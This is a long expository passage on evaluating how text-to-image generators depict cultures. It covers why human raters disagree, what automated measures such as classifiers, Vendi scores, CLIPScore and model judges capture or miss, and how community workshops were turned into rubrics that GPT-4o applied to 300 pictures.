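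**Gender.** The ten-country study found almost no overall difference between men's and women's scores, but there were differences in opposite directions within countries. In Chile, women gave higher scores than men (0.80 against 0.68), while in China they gave lower scores (0.60 against 0.70). A single adjustment therefore couldn't correct for gender in all countries.

**Living abroad.** Emigrants may judge a picture by what foreigners have said to them, as the Irish evaluators abroad did with the Guinness. This effect is hard to distinguish from others. The only woman in the Nigerian group found one picture demeaning and unsatisfactory, while both men liked it. She was also the only one of the three who still lived in Nigeria. The difference could come from her gender, where she lived or her own taste, and three people are too few to separate these.

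People sometimes disagree because they have understood the task differently. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how generators depict less familiar cultural objects, found that a major cause of disagreement was a mismatch between what raters thought and the number they chose. One person rating a cowboy hat had apparently misunderstood which end of the scale was high. Others differed in how much weight they gave to the general subject and to its details. Holtermann and colleagues asked three people to assign each picture to one of five cultures. One list of options included both "Arabic" and "Algerian", so two people could reasonably give different answers for the same Algerian scene. Holtermann and colleagues also attribute low agreement to raters' uneven familiarity with the cultures listed.

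People can make the same complaint and still give different scores. In the study by Nayak and colleagues, two Chinese raters both said that a bowl did not contain the porridge eaten at the Laba festival, but one gave the picture 0 for matching the prompt and the other gave it 0.5. Alpha counts this as a disagreement. In other cases, raters noticed different faults. For a prompt about Sikh children in an Indian classroom, one rater said that the children looked foreign, and another said that Sikh girls don't wear turbans. These comments complement each other, and a developer could act on both.

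"Demeaning" is open to interpretation too. Kiden and colleagues' spreadsheet did not specify whether evaluators should consider their own feelings, those of other members of the culture, or the effect on foreigners. A Swiss evaluator thinking about tourists and an Irish evaluator thinking about an awkward conversation in London would be answering different questions. Asking each question separately would probably remove some of the disagreement, and the remaining disagreement would be more informative.

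### What to do with disagreement

The simplest response is to average the scores. This makes sense when the differences are mostly slips, because it reduces the influence of one careless answer. It works badly when one person knows more than the others. The lederhosen picture's average coherence score was 3.3 out of 5, which suggests a fairly coherent picture and hides the judgement of the only evaluator who recognised the mistake. Averaging can also hide objections. The Nigerian evaluators' satisfaction scores were 4, 2 and 5, so the picture looks acceptable on average. A majority vote on whether it was demeaning would also have gone against the woman who objected. If a picture insults mainly the women in a community, any mostly male sample could have the same result.

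A second option is to drop disputed criteria, as Johnson and colleagues did in their rubrics. The remaining criteria have broad support, which is useful if a developer wants a short list of faults that nearly everyone would like fixed. But people tend to agree about visible errors, such as a badly drawn landmark, and to disagree about connotation, so this approach would often remove the thick criteria and leave the thin ones. It would also remove complaints that only a minority has the experience to make. Relying on a single rater has a similar effect, because the data then omit disagreement that exists in the community.

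Deliberation works best when people disagree because some of them lack knowledge. The French-speaking Swiss could have changed their scores as soon as someone told them that lederhosen are Bavarian. Discussion can also reveal that two people have understood a question differently. But it is slow, and a group may reach agreement because some members give in. Qadri and colleagues found that when people want different things from a picture, as in the argument about Pakistani women's clothes, talking could change views but did not always produce consensus. They value the discussion partly because it shows what the dispute is about.

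The remaining option is to report each view with its reasons and some information about who holds it. Kiden and colleagues recommend publishing evaluators' demographics and positionality for this purpose. A reader can then see that two people found a picture acceptable and one found it demeaning, and why. But readers may treat one woman's answer as the view of Nigerian women. To report how a subgroup sees a picture, researchers need to recruit many more of its members than these workshops did, and choose them so that gender, age and residence don't all vary together.

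These responses suit different causes, so researchers should read the comments before choosing one. They can correct a misread scale by asking the rater again, and settle a factual dispute by finding out who is right. They should report a lasting difference in values without trying to resolve it. A developer still has to decide what the generator will draw, but may not have to choose one view over the other. The Pakistani man, for example, wanted one picture in four to show a modern woman and did not ask to replace the other three.

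## What automated measures count and what they miss

A program can score tens of thousands of pictures, far more than any workshop could discuss. But it calculates only a simpler stand-in for how a group is portrayed. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the program calculates and what researchers assume when they treat the result as evidence about representation.

### Classifiers for apparent gender and skin tone

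The simplest measures count people. Researchers generate many pictures from a prompt that names no group, such as "A photo of a doctor". A classifier, which is software that sorts pictures into fixed categories, then labels each person's apparent gender or skin tone. The score is the share of pictures in each category. *Towards Globally Responsible and Human-Centered Text-to-Image Evaluations* (Qadri, Shelby and Denton, 2023) describes how Jaemin Cho and others used this method in 2022 to look for stereotypes.

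The researchers have to assume that the classifier makes few mistakes and that its mistakes don't depend on the group. Suppose a generator draws women in half its pictures, and the classifier labels 20% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women. The measured share of women will be 42.5%. If the classifier mistakes women in headscarves for men more often than it does other women, the generator will seem to draw fewer women for Pakistan than for France even when the real shares are equal.

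Automated measures also rely on the assumption that their categories matter to the people depicted. Qadri and colleagues draw on discussions by South Asian participants, who also looked for class, caste, region and nationality, none of which a skin-tone classifier would detect. The participants judged these from clothes, belongings, city landscapes and the script on signs.

Finally, someone has to choose a target for comparison. For pictures of doctors, the target share of women could be their share among real doctors or it could be half, and the classifier's output doesn't determine which is fairer.

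### Similarity to reference photographs

Another approach is to compare generated pictures with real ones. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, did this for everyday objects such as cars, stoves and bags. (Melissa Hall of Meta, who led the study, is not the Hall who wrote about World Wide Dishes.) Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network called Inception v3 converts every picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar features lie close together.
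2. The program draws a sphere around each real photograph, reaching as far as one of its nearest neighbours among the other real photographs.
3. Precision, the measure of realism, is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere.
4. Coverage, the measure of diversity, is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture.

Suppose there are 100 real photographs of cars in Africa, each with a sphere around it, and 100 generated pictures. If 90 of the generated pictures fall inside spheres, precision is 90%. If all 90 fall inside the same ten spheres, coverage is only 10%. The generated pictures then look realistic but show very few of the kinds of car in the photographs.

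The main reference set was GeoDE, for which people in six world regions photographed objects around them. Hall and colleagues tested five generators in 2023, using 27 kinds of object with 180 photographs of each per region. Generated pictures tended to have lower precision and coverage when the prompt named Africa, East Asia or West Asia than when it named Europe or the Americas. Generated cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert landscapes, which were rare in the real photographs. In four of the five generators, adding a region to the prompt lowered both precision and coverage.

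The result for Africa changed when Hall and colleagues used a different reference set, Dollar Street, whose photographers sought out poor and remote places. With this set, adding the region improved the scores for Africa. Hall and colleagues think this is because Dollar Street has more low-income settings, which resemble the stereotyped pictures. A generator can therefore seem to represent Africa better or worse depending on which reference photographs are used. The Ugandan evaluators who objected to seeing only huts and poverty would have good reason to object to Dollar Street as the standard.

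### Diversity scores

Researchers can also measure the variety in a set of pictures without comparing them to photographs. In *Beyond Aesthetics*, Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CUBE from about 300,000 dishes, landmarks, clothes and art forms from eight countries. They took the items from the database Wikidata and used a language model to remove errors and add missing popular items.

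To measure diversity, they gave generators prompts that name only a type of thing, such as "Image of tourist landmarks". They generated eight pictures at a time, matched each to the most similar item on the list and recorded its country and continent. They then calculated a Vendi score, which is the effective number of different things in a set. When two pictures count as either the same or different, the formula is:

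Vendi score = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of pictures in category i. If four of the eight landmarks are in France, two in Italy and two in Japan, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the score is 2.8 effective countries. Grouped by continent, the same pictures score 1.8, because France and Italy fall into one category. Kannen and colleagues divide the score by the number of pictures and multiply it by their average quality. With an average quality of 0.5, the country score would be 2.8 ÷ 8 × 0.5, or about 0.18 out of a possible 1.

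The quality figure comes from HPSv2, a model trained on about 790,000 human preferences. Using it assumes that those preferences are a good guide to pictures of any culture. Matching each picture to its nearest item also hides errors, since a badly inaccurate picture of a temple still counts as the temple it most resembles. The score also rewards variety regardless of what the pictures show, so eight clichéd pictures from eight countries would get the maximum score for country diversity.

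Kannen and colleagues asked people from each country to judge accuracy because they did not trust automated measures to do it. The models behind those measures had learned from data with little cultural variety. On a five-point scale for how well a picture matched the named dish, Google's Imagen 2 averaged 3.4 for American dishes and 1.9 for Brazilian ones.

Nayak and colleagues used a Vendi score to check their decision to show raters only one picture per prompt. They generated four pictures for each prompt with the open model Flux and found that, by this measure, the four amounted to only 1.5 distinct pictures on average. They also checked by hand the pictures for 20 prompts where raters had already reported a cultural fault. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures had the same fault. For example, all four pictures for a prompt about visitors removing their shoes at a Hindu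 temple showed people with their shoes on. The Vendi score measures how varied the pictures are, so it can't detect a cultural fault that they share.

Researchers continue to develop such scores. *GeoDiv* (2026), for instance, is a newer framework for measuring geographical diversity.

### Lists of known stereotypes

Researchers can also start with recorded stereotypes and check whether they appear in generated pictures. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) used an existing list that pairs nationalities with words, such as Mexicans with "sombrero". Three annotators decided which of its 1,994 words a picture could show, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three accepted. They generated 15 pictures for each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators saw each picture with a mix of that nationality's stereotypes and an equal number of random words from the list,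 and selected every word the picture showed.

The score is a ratio:

stereotypical tendency = average rate of stereotypical words ÷ average rate of random words

If annotators selected the stereotypical words 30% of the time and the random ones 10% of the time, the ratio would be 3, which was the average across nationalities. Without the random words, a researcher could not tell whether "colourful" applied to pictures of Indians in particular or to nearly all pictures.

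For Nigerians the ratio was 27, and for Swedes, Danes and some others it was infinite because annotators selected none of the random words. Such ratios are hard to compare. Rates of 27% and 1% give the same ratio as rates of 2.7% and 0.1%, although stereotypes would be ten times as common in the first case. Researchers should publish both rates as well as the ratio.

Jha and colleagues also tried automating the checks that people had done. Software wrote 50 captions for each picture and searched them for words on the list, giving more weight to words that were common in one nationality's captions but rare in the others. This search can miss a stereotype if the captions describe it in words that are not on the list.

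Both versions can find only the stereotypes on the list, which covers groups very unevenly. It has 63 visual words for Australians, 34 for Indians and one for each of about 30 groups, including the Swiss. Yet the Swiss evaluators in the study by Kiden and colleagues found a stereotype in every picture. All the annotators for *ViSAGe* lived in the United States, though they identified with different nationalities. They could recognise a sombrero, but some would not have known what a particular beard or headscarf suggests to people in Pakistan.

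### Image-text match

The most common way to check whether a picture fits its prompt is CLIPScore, which uses the CLIP model to convert both into lists of numbers. The formula, as given in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), is:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the list for the text and v is the list for the picture. The cosine, cos(c, v), is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the text becomes (1, 0) and the picture becomes (0.28, 0.96), both have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28. The CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.28, or 0.70. A negative cosine gives a score of 0. Some papers, including *DIG In*, leave out the 2.5 and would report 0.28 here, so scores from different papers may be on different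 scales.

*CLIPScore* (2021) proposed its measure for judging captions rather than generated pictures. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The score matched human judgements well for literal captions, but less well for news captions, which require more context. Researchers who use it to judge cultural pictures assume that the web pairs words and pictures in ways the people depicted would accept. If most web pictures captioned "Indian woman" show saris, a sari will tend to raise a generated picture's score for that caption.

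Some newer measures score a picture using questions about it. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a bride, and another model answers them from the picture. This makes it easier to see why a picture lost points, but the questions cover only what the prompt states. Other measures use a model judge, which rates the picture directly and may give reasons.

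### Rates, comparisons and repeated tests

Automated measures can estimate how often a generator produces something, which a discussion can't. If a feature appears in half of 1,000 independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 40 pictures, it is about 15.

Automated measures also make it practical to compare generators. *DIG In* scored about 29,000 pictures per generator for each type of prompt. A person spending one minute on each picture would need about 486 hours to look at that many. Unexpectedly, the newer versions of Stable Diffusion tended to have lower precision and coverage than the older one, which a workshop with four pictures per prompt could not have established. The reason may be that further training on attractive pictures had moved the newer versions' output away from ordinary photographs.

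Finally, a developer can repeat the same test after an update. Suppose saris appeared in 60% of pictures of Indian women before the update and 50% afterwards. The difference would be clear with 1,000 pictures from each version, but with 20 from each it could easily be chance. The developer must also keep the measuring software unchanged, or the difference might come from that software rather than the generator.

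A large sample doesn't remove every bias. Imagen 3 refused 290 of the 983 prompts that Nayak and colleagues tried, mainly because of its rules about depicting children. Software that scores only finished pictures doesn't count these refusals. If a classifier mislabels women in headscarves, scoring a million pictures will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

### Matching measures to community criteria

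The five criteria that Qadri and colleagues drew from their South Asian workshops make it possible to say what each measure covers.

| Measure | What it can help to find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and skin-tone classifiers | Missingness, if the absent group fits a category | Missing castes or regions; connotation |
| Reference photographs | Incorrectness; missingness, if the photographs include what is absent | Most problems of coherence and connotation |
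| Diversity scores | A narrow range of subjects, which may indicate missingness | What is missing; whether the variety is appropriate |
| Stereotype lists | Connotations that someone has already recorded | Unrecorded or local connotations; missingness |
| Image-text match | Incorrectness, if a named object is absent | Specificity; things that people expect but the prompt doesn't state |

Qadri and colleagues consider incorrectness the criterion closest to existing automated evaluation. They leave the question of which methods suit the other criteria to future research.

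Once someone has identified a problem, automated measures may be able to count it. A researcher might not have thought to look for post offices, railway stations and beaches before the workshop in Sri Lanka, but an object detector could now search 1,000 pictures of the country for all three. With enough labelled photographs, a classifier might also learn to distinguish Marathi saris from northern ones.

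Coherence is harder to measure because the fault often lies in a combination. A program could detect jewellery and perhaps the Pakistani Press Club, but not that the two don't belong together. A programmer could add a rule for that combination, but would need many more rules for other places and occasions. Connotation is harder still, since a beard may be ordinary in one picture but part of a stereotype when every man has one.

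### Kendall's tau

To check whether a measure reflects people's judgements, researchers often compare two rankings of the same pictures, one by the measure and one by people. Kendall's tau compares them pair by pair. For each pair of pictures, either both rankings put the same picture higher or they disagree. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

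Suppose people rank four pictures A, B, C, D, and the measure ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, only B and C are in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means the measure does no better than tossing a coin for each pair. With a tau of 0.5, the measure orders only 75 out of 100 pairs as people do and 25 the other way round, since (75 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.5.

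If people rate pictures on a three-point scale, many pairs will be tied, and researchers have to use a version of tau that adjusts for ties. Tau also ignores the size of differences. Swapping two adjacent pictures lowers it by the same amount whether the pictures are nearly equal or one is excellent and the other insulting.

Another common statistic, Spearman's correlation, compares each picture's position in the two rankings instead of counting pairs. It also runs from −1 to 1, but its values are usually further from zero than tau's for the same data.

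### Agreement with people from the places depicted

Nayak and colleagues tested seven automated measures on pictures that people from ten countries had rated. They took descriptions of each country's customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource. A language model turned these descriptions into prompts, and three people from the country checked each prompt. Four generators then produced the pictures, which received 10,911 ratings in total.

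UnifiedReward, a model trained on human ratings, agreed best with people on how well a picture matched its prompt, including things they would expect without being told. Its Spearman correlation with people's scores was 0.31, compared with 0.38 between people. VIEScore, which used GPT-4o as a judge, reached 0.30. VIEScore agreed best with people on the overall score, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.42 between people. CLIPScore did poorly throughout. A measure built to judge image quality had almost no correlation with people's quality ratings.

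If the scores followed a bell curve and had no ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.31 would correspond to a tau of about 0.21, and the measure would order about 60 of 100 pairs as people did. By the same conversion, people would agree with one another on about 63 of 100 pairs. This is only a rough guide, because the real ratings had many ties. But it suggests that the best measure agreed with people almost as often as an individual rater did, mainly because the raters agreed so little with one another.

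However, similar scores can have different reasons behind them. Nayak and colleagues selected pictures for which at least two people had explained a fault, then had four language models rate how closely VIEScore's explanations matched the people's. The average rating was 2.19 out of 5, so a developer who relied on VIEScore's explanations would often try to fix the wrong thing.

People's overall scores are also an incomplete standard. They correlated at 0.68 with prompt match and 0.45 with image quality, but only −0.21 with whether the rater had found a stereotype. A measure could therefore predict overall scores quite well while hardly reflecting stereotypes. For example, ranking the four generators by prompt match would put Flux last, even though it had the lowest rate of stereotypes.

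In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) examined how judgements depend on where people live. They collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotated pictures showed six common objects, such as cooking pots and storefronts, and came from GeoDE and two generators. One person in each region judged each picture or comparison.

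People often recognised plain bags and ordinary streets as typical of their own region when outsiders did not. Outsiders were more likely to accept rural scenes and simple infrastructure as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia. One annotator from Southeast Asia expected European backgrounds to be "classy or elegant". Another annotator used Google to look for pictures of Africa, so the human judgments used as a standard may partly reflect the same web that the generators were trained on.

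CLIPScore was useful for checking whether a picture showed an object but misleading for checking whether it represented a region. When Hall and colleagues compared a picture with an object's name, a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.21 to 0.25, depending on the source of the pictures, reliably indicated that people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia would see the object. When they compared it with a region's name, generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia could score 2 to 5 points higher than real photographs or generated pictures of Europe. The higher-scoring pictures also tended to be strongly stereotyped. Hall and colleagues therefore advise researchers to avoid the regional version or use it with caution.

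They also found that two newer networks, CLIP and DINOv2, matched people's judgements of similarity much better than Inception v3, which was used to compute the precision and coverage scores in *DIG In*. This is a good reason to repeat the earlier measurements with a newer network, though it doesn't reverse the earlier findings. The 2024 study is limited because it treated each continent as a single place, so a person in Kenya counted as an insider for pictures meant to show anywhere in Africa.

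### Better scores for worse pictures

A measure becomes more dangerous when developers use it as a target. For example, developers who count hijabs as a sign of diversity might tune a model to show more of them, but a Kashmiri participant in the workshops by Qadri and colleagues did not consider hijabs a sign of diversity in her region. She said that "what might be diversity in the First World might actually be monotony".

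If a measure counts hijabs as a sign of religious inclusion, a generator's score doubles when it goes from drawing them on half the women in Kashmir to drawing them on all. But the pictures no longer include the Muslim women without hijabs and the non-Muslim women whom she wanted to see. A Vendi score with two categories, hijab and no hijab, would correctly fall from 2 to 1. It still wouldn't distinguish a Muslim woman from a Hindu woman if both had their heads uncovered, so someone who knows Kashmir has to choose the categories.

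More variety can also be wrong, as when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024. If four pictures each showed a soldier of a different race, a diversity score based on race would be 4, while a historically accurate set would score close to 1. The higher-scoring pictures would falsify history and put people whom the Nazis considered inferior into Nazi uniforms.

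Comparing the images with historical photographs might have caught the error, but a developer would have to know that this prompt calls for accuracy rather than variety. The episode shows that a rule such as "show a range of people" can improve pictures of doctors but make pictures of a specific historical group inaccurate. It isn't evidence that Google was trying to raise a particular score.

Adding cultural detail carries a similar risk. Nayak and colleagues had a language model expand the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country with objects, family members and settings that the generators tended to leave out. The average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Some additions, such as the priest at a Hindu wedding, are probably real improvements. But a language model can also add a koala to a picture of an Australian politician. To tell improvements from additions like the koala, Nayak and colleagues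 would have needed people from each country to rate the new pictures, because VIEScore agrees only weakly with their ratings.

### The case for better measures

One reply to these criticisms is that developers should improve bad measures rather than abandon them. If developers stop measuring, they will still change their generators, but nobody will know whether a change reduced the number of saris or huts. Discussion has weaknesses too. According to Kiden and colleagues, earlier researchers found that automated measures of culture did not match people's perceptions, but also that human evaluations were often unreliable and hard to repeat. Those researchers proposed combining the two.

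Training on human ratings may improve automated measures. UnifiedReward's scores for prompt match had a correlation of 0.31 with people's scores, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from, which lacked this training. The training did not focus on culture. Giving VIEScore the instructions written for human raters raised its correlation only from 0.30 to 0.32, so better instructions alone may not help much.

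Community research can also help researchers decide what to measure. The 2023 discussions in South Asia produced more than 500 prompts, such as "A person in a marketplace" and "A Bangladeshi person in a marketplace", which researchers can use to test automatically for cultural defaults. Hall and colleagues suggest comparing judgements from people inside and outside a region. Pictures that outsiders accept as typical but insiders reject are likely to contain stereotypes. *CuRe* instead approximates human judgement by scoring generators on how much they benefit from extra details about a cultural object in the prompt.

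Qadri and colleagues would accept part of this reply, since they want thin evaluation as well as thick. But they argue there is no objective ideal of representation for a measure to approach. More training data might teach a model what Laba porridge looks like, but it won't settle the Pakistani participants' disagreement about electricity poles, and training on their average score would produce a compromise that neither side asked for.

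Wide use of a single measure would make this worse. Kiden and colleagues warn that when many developers rely on the same ranking, their systems can all exclude the same people. Every generator would then badly depict any group that the measure misses, and switching products would not help. They cite a proposal to use benchmarks less to rank systems and more to map what systems can and can't do, with a clear scope for each test. A score for hijabs in pictures of India, for example, would come with a warning not to use it for Kashmir.

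## Turning community judgement into a rubric that a model can apply

An automated measure can reflect a community's judgement if its criteria are based on what members say. For six objects, Johnson and colleagues turned workshop participants' comments into rubrics, or lists of criteria for checking each image. They then had a model judge apply the rubrics to 300 new images.

### From a vague concept to a score

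Their method follows a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. In *Measurement Validity* (2001), they asked researchers to keep disputes about what a concept means apart from disputes about how well someone has measured it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the framework to generative AI. It has four levels:

1. **The background concept** is everything people mean by a term such as "demeaning".
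2. **The systematised concept** is an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe.
3. **The measurement instrument** is the practical means of measuring, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators.
4. **The measurements** are the resulting scores.

Researchers first turn a vague concept into an explicit definition (systematisation), then turn the definition into an instrument (operationalisation) and use it to produce scores (application). They should also question the validity of the definition, the instrument and the scores, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation.

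Their running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematise it, researchers might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and disabled people, and list the kinds of wording that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They would also specify how to combine the counts, here by adding them up. Operationalisation covers practical decisions such as who will annotate the text and what guidelines they will follow.

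Members of these groups can dispute the list without any technical knowledge. They might object that it leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Once researchers build the definition into a classifier, the same choices still affect every score, but people outside the field can hardly find them, let alone change them. Non-technical people therefore have the most influence during systematisation.

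According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument. For instance, the crowdworkers for two popular tests of stereotyping had only a general definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. The raters whom Kiden and colleagues asked about "demeaning" pictures had a similar problem.

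Writing the definition gives a community only partial control. Someone still has to choose the software and the pictures, and Wallach and colleagues expect the definition itself to change because of cost and feasibility. If the community takes part only at the start, it could later lose a criterion because checking it is too expensive.

The framework also has a limit that matters for thick evaluation. Adcock later wrote that it does not extend to interpretive research, in which scholars study how people understand their own lives and don't usually see themselves as measuring anything. Critics had said that he and Collier neglected people's accounts of themselves. Adcock replied that they had allowed, though briefly, for definitions that reflect the viewpoint of the people under study. Johnson and colleagues went much further by asking those people for the criteria. But a rubric only measures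 whether a picture meets the criteria, so it cannot replace a discussion of what the picture means.

### Workshops on six objects

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Johnson and colleagues held online workshops with 10 blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each community discussed two objects:

- **United Kingdom:** the guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille
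- **Tamil Nadu:** the pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds, and the mridangam, a drum used in South Indian classical music
- **Kerala:** the Kasavu sari, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, or snake boat

Participants judged whether each picture was fit to show, and also said what a picture of the object must include, which features could vary and which mattered most. The UK workshops included real photographs as well as generated pictures, partly because a photograph of a notetaker with a correct keyboard was easier to find than to generate.

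The researchers then separated criteria from justifications. A criterion is a visible feature, such as a straight handle on a guide cane. A justification is the reason someone gave for it, in this case that a curved handle makes the cane look like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. The researchers turned the criteria into yes-or-no rubric items and used the justifications as headings to group them.

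The researchers left out features that participants considered less essential or disagreed about. For example, participants disagreed about whether a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. The six rubrics have 48 criteria in total, and a picture passes only if it meets every criterion for its object.

The full rubric for a guide cane has seven criteria under two headings.

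**A blind person must be able to use the object:**

- The cane is not deformed.
- The handle is not curved or crooked.
- The cane is a long stick, about five feet in length.
- The body has white sections.
- There is a tip at the bottom.

**Viewers must not confuse it with more dominant objects, such as those used mainly by sighted people:**

- It is not a wooden walking stick.
- It has no decorative stripes like those on a candy cane.

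One workshop picture showed a deep brown wooden cane with a curved grip and a straight rubber tip. It would fail the rubric because of its handle, its lack of white and its wooden material, although many sighted people might accept it as a picture of a cane.

Participants in all three communities cared whether the object would work and whether viewers could tell it from similar objects. People from Tamil Nadu explained that players need the leather straps along the mridangam to tune it. A participant from Kerala said of the Kasavu sari that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

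A yes-or-no rubric cannot record that one acceptable picture is better than another. Real braille notetakers can have a braille keyboard or an ordinary lettered one. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and fit their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. But the rubric accepts both, so a generator that never drew a braille keyboard could still get a perfect score.

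### The rubrics that GPT-4o wrote

Companies often have a language model write the criteria, so Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object and compared the results.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | Community rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Has a screen or output display for visual feedback | Is not a laptop or calculator with a screen |
| Guide cane | Has a red band near the bottom | Does not mention red bands |
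| Snake boat | Has decorations such as colourful flags | Has a plain wooden bow |
| Mridangam | Does not mention the black disc on the drumheads | Has a raised black disc on both drumheads |
| Pallanguzhi | Has seven pits in each row | Has at least five pits in each row |
| Kasavu sari | Is made of cotton or silk | Is made of cotton |

Requiring a screen is the most serious mistake. Many braille notetakers have no screen because users read the braille by touch, so a correct picture of one would have failed GPT-4o's rubric. Requiring a red band on the cane is a subtler mistake. The researchers learned in the workshops that red tape on a cane often signals that its user is both deaf and blind, so pictures of canes used by people who are blind but not deaf would have failed too.

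GPT-4o did better on the Kasavu sari, where its rubric largely overlapped with the community's. Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could have a model write the first rubric, ask a few community members to check it, and hold full workshops only if the rubric is badly wrong. This would save a lot of time, but people who see a finished list may accept it without thinking of what is missing.

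The researchers had a model released in 2024 write only one rubric per object, and a newer model may correctly describe a mridangam as having black discs. But better factual knowledge would not show which of several accurate pictures a community prefers, as with the two keyboards.

### Applying the rubrics to 300 pictures

For the test, Johnson and colleagues generated ten pictures of each object with each of five image generators: DALL-E 3, GPT Image-1, Flux.1 Dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion 3. For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops and led the writing of the rubric then checked all 50 pictures.

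Only 44 of the 300 pictures met every criterion in their rubric, and 29 of those came from GPT Image-1. None came from Flux, and no generator produced an acceptable snake boat. GPT Image-1's drums failed mainly because they had decorative patterns on the body, while every drum from the other generators lacked the black disc.

The comparison between generators is not entirely fair because they did not all receive the same prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 had produced images of food and buildings for "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", so the researchers gave the Stable Diffusion and Flux models longer prompts that DALL-E 3's rewriter had produced for the Indian objects. One published example describes a Kasavu sari "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", but the rubric requires a picture that clearly shows the pleats and drape, so a generator that followed the prompt closely would fail. Another describes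 a snake boat with intricate carvings, which could lead a generator to decorate the bow.

GPT-4o then served as the model judge. It received each picture with the prompt and the rubric, including the headings, and scored each criterion 1 or 0. The researchers ran it five times per picture and averaged the scores. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures.

| Object | Researcher accepted | Judge accepted | Agreement | Agreement if the judge had rejected everything | Share of the judge's accepted pictures that were right |
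|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | about 76% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | about 25% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | about 33% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | about 36% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | about 50% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

Agreement of 78% to 88% can mislead, as the braille notetaker results show. The researcher accepted 4 of the 50 pictures. On average over the five runs, the judge agreed on 65% of those, or 2.6 pictures. It agreed on 83% of the other 46 and wrongly accepted the rest, about 8 pictures. The judge therefore accepted about 10 pictures, and the researcher had accepted only about a quarter of them.

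The judge's overall agreement with the researcher was (2.6 + 38.2) ÷ 50, or 82%. A program that rejected every picture would have agreed on 46 of the 50, or 92%. The judge did better than such a program only for the guide cane, where the researcher had accepted enough pictures to make rejecting them all a poor guess.

Rejecting every picture is useless because it never finds a good one. About 25% of the notetaker pictures that the judge accepted were right, compared with 8% for pictures chosen at random. The judge could help someone who wants a shortlist to check by hand, although it would miss one or two of the four good pictures. It would be a bad choice for a company that planned to show users everything the judge accepted.

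The errors also distort comparisons over time. If a developer fixed how the generator depicts the snake boat and the judge's score rose from 17% to 30%, nobody could tell from the score how many boats were now right.

### What the judge misread

The judge's agreement with the researcher varied widely between criteria. It was above 80% for 44% of the criteria and below 50% for these five:

| Criterion | Researcher: pictures that met it | Judge: pictures that met it | Agreement |
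|---|---|---|---|
| Notetaker: dots form valid braille | 10% | 66% | 39% |
| Mridangam: leather straps run along the body | 32% | 88% | 39% |
| Snake boat: the stern is a straight, pointed tip angled slightly upward | 2% | 59% | 43% |
| Mridangam: no detailed patterns on the body | 34% | 86% | 44% |
| Mridangam: the drumheads are animal skin | 26% | 74% | 46% |

Johnson and colleagues observe that the judge did badly when a criterion concerned a specific shape or spatial arrangement. Valid braille, for instance, consists of cells with two columns and three or four rows of dots, but scattered dots look much the same to someone who doesn't know this. The judge also did badly on materials, such as drum skin or the type of wood in a pallanguzhi board, which people also find hard to identify from a picture.

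The judge made these mistakes on important criteria. Only five notetaker pictures had valid braille, and four of those five met all the other criteria. The braille criterion therefore almost determined the result by itself, yet the judge was less accurate on it than on any other notetaker criterion. The judge also detected only 18% of the drums with unwanted patterns, which were the main fault in pictures from the best generator.

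The judge often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. It missed invalid braille in about two-thirds of the pictures that contained it, but still rejected most of them, partly because it reported faults that the researcher did not. It found a laptop-like device with a screen in 33% of the notetaker pictures, while the researcher found one in only 8%. A developer who relied on these scores would spend too much effort on removing laptop-like devices and too little on correcting the braille.

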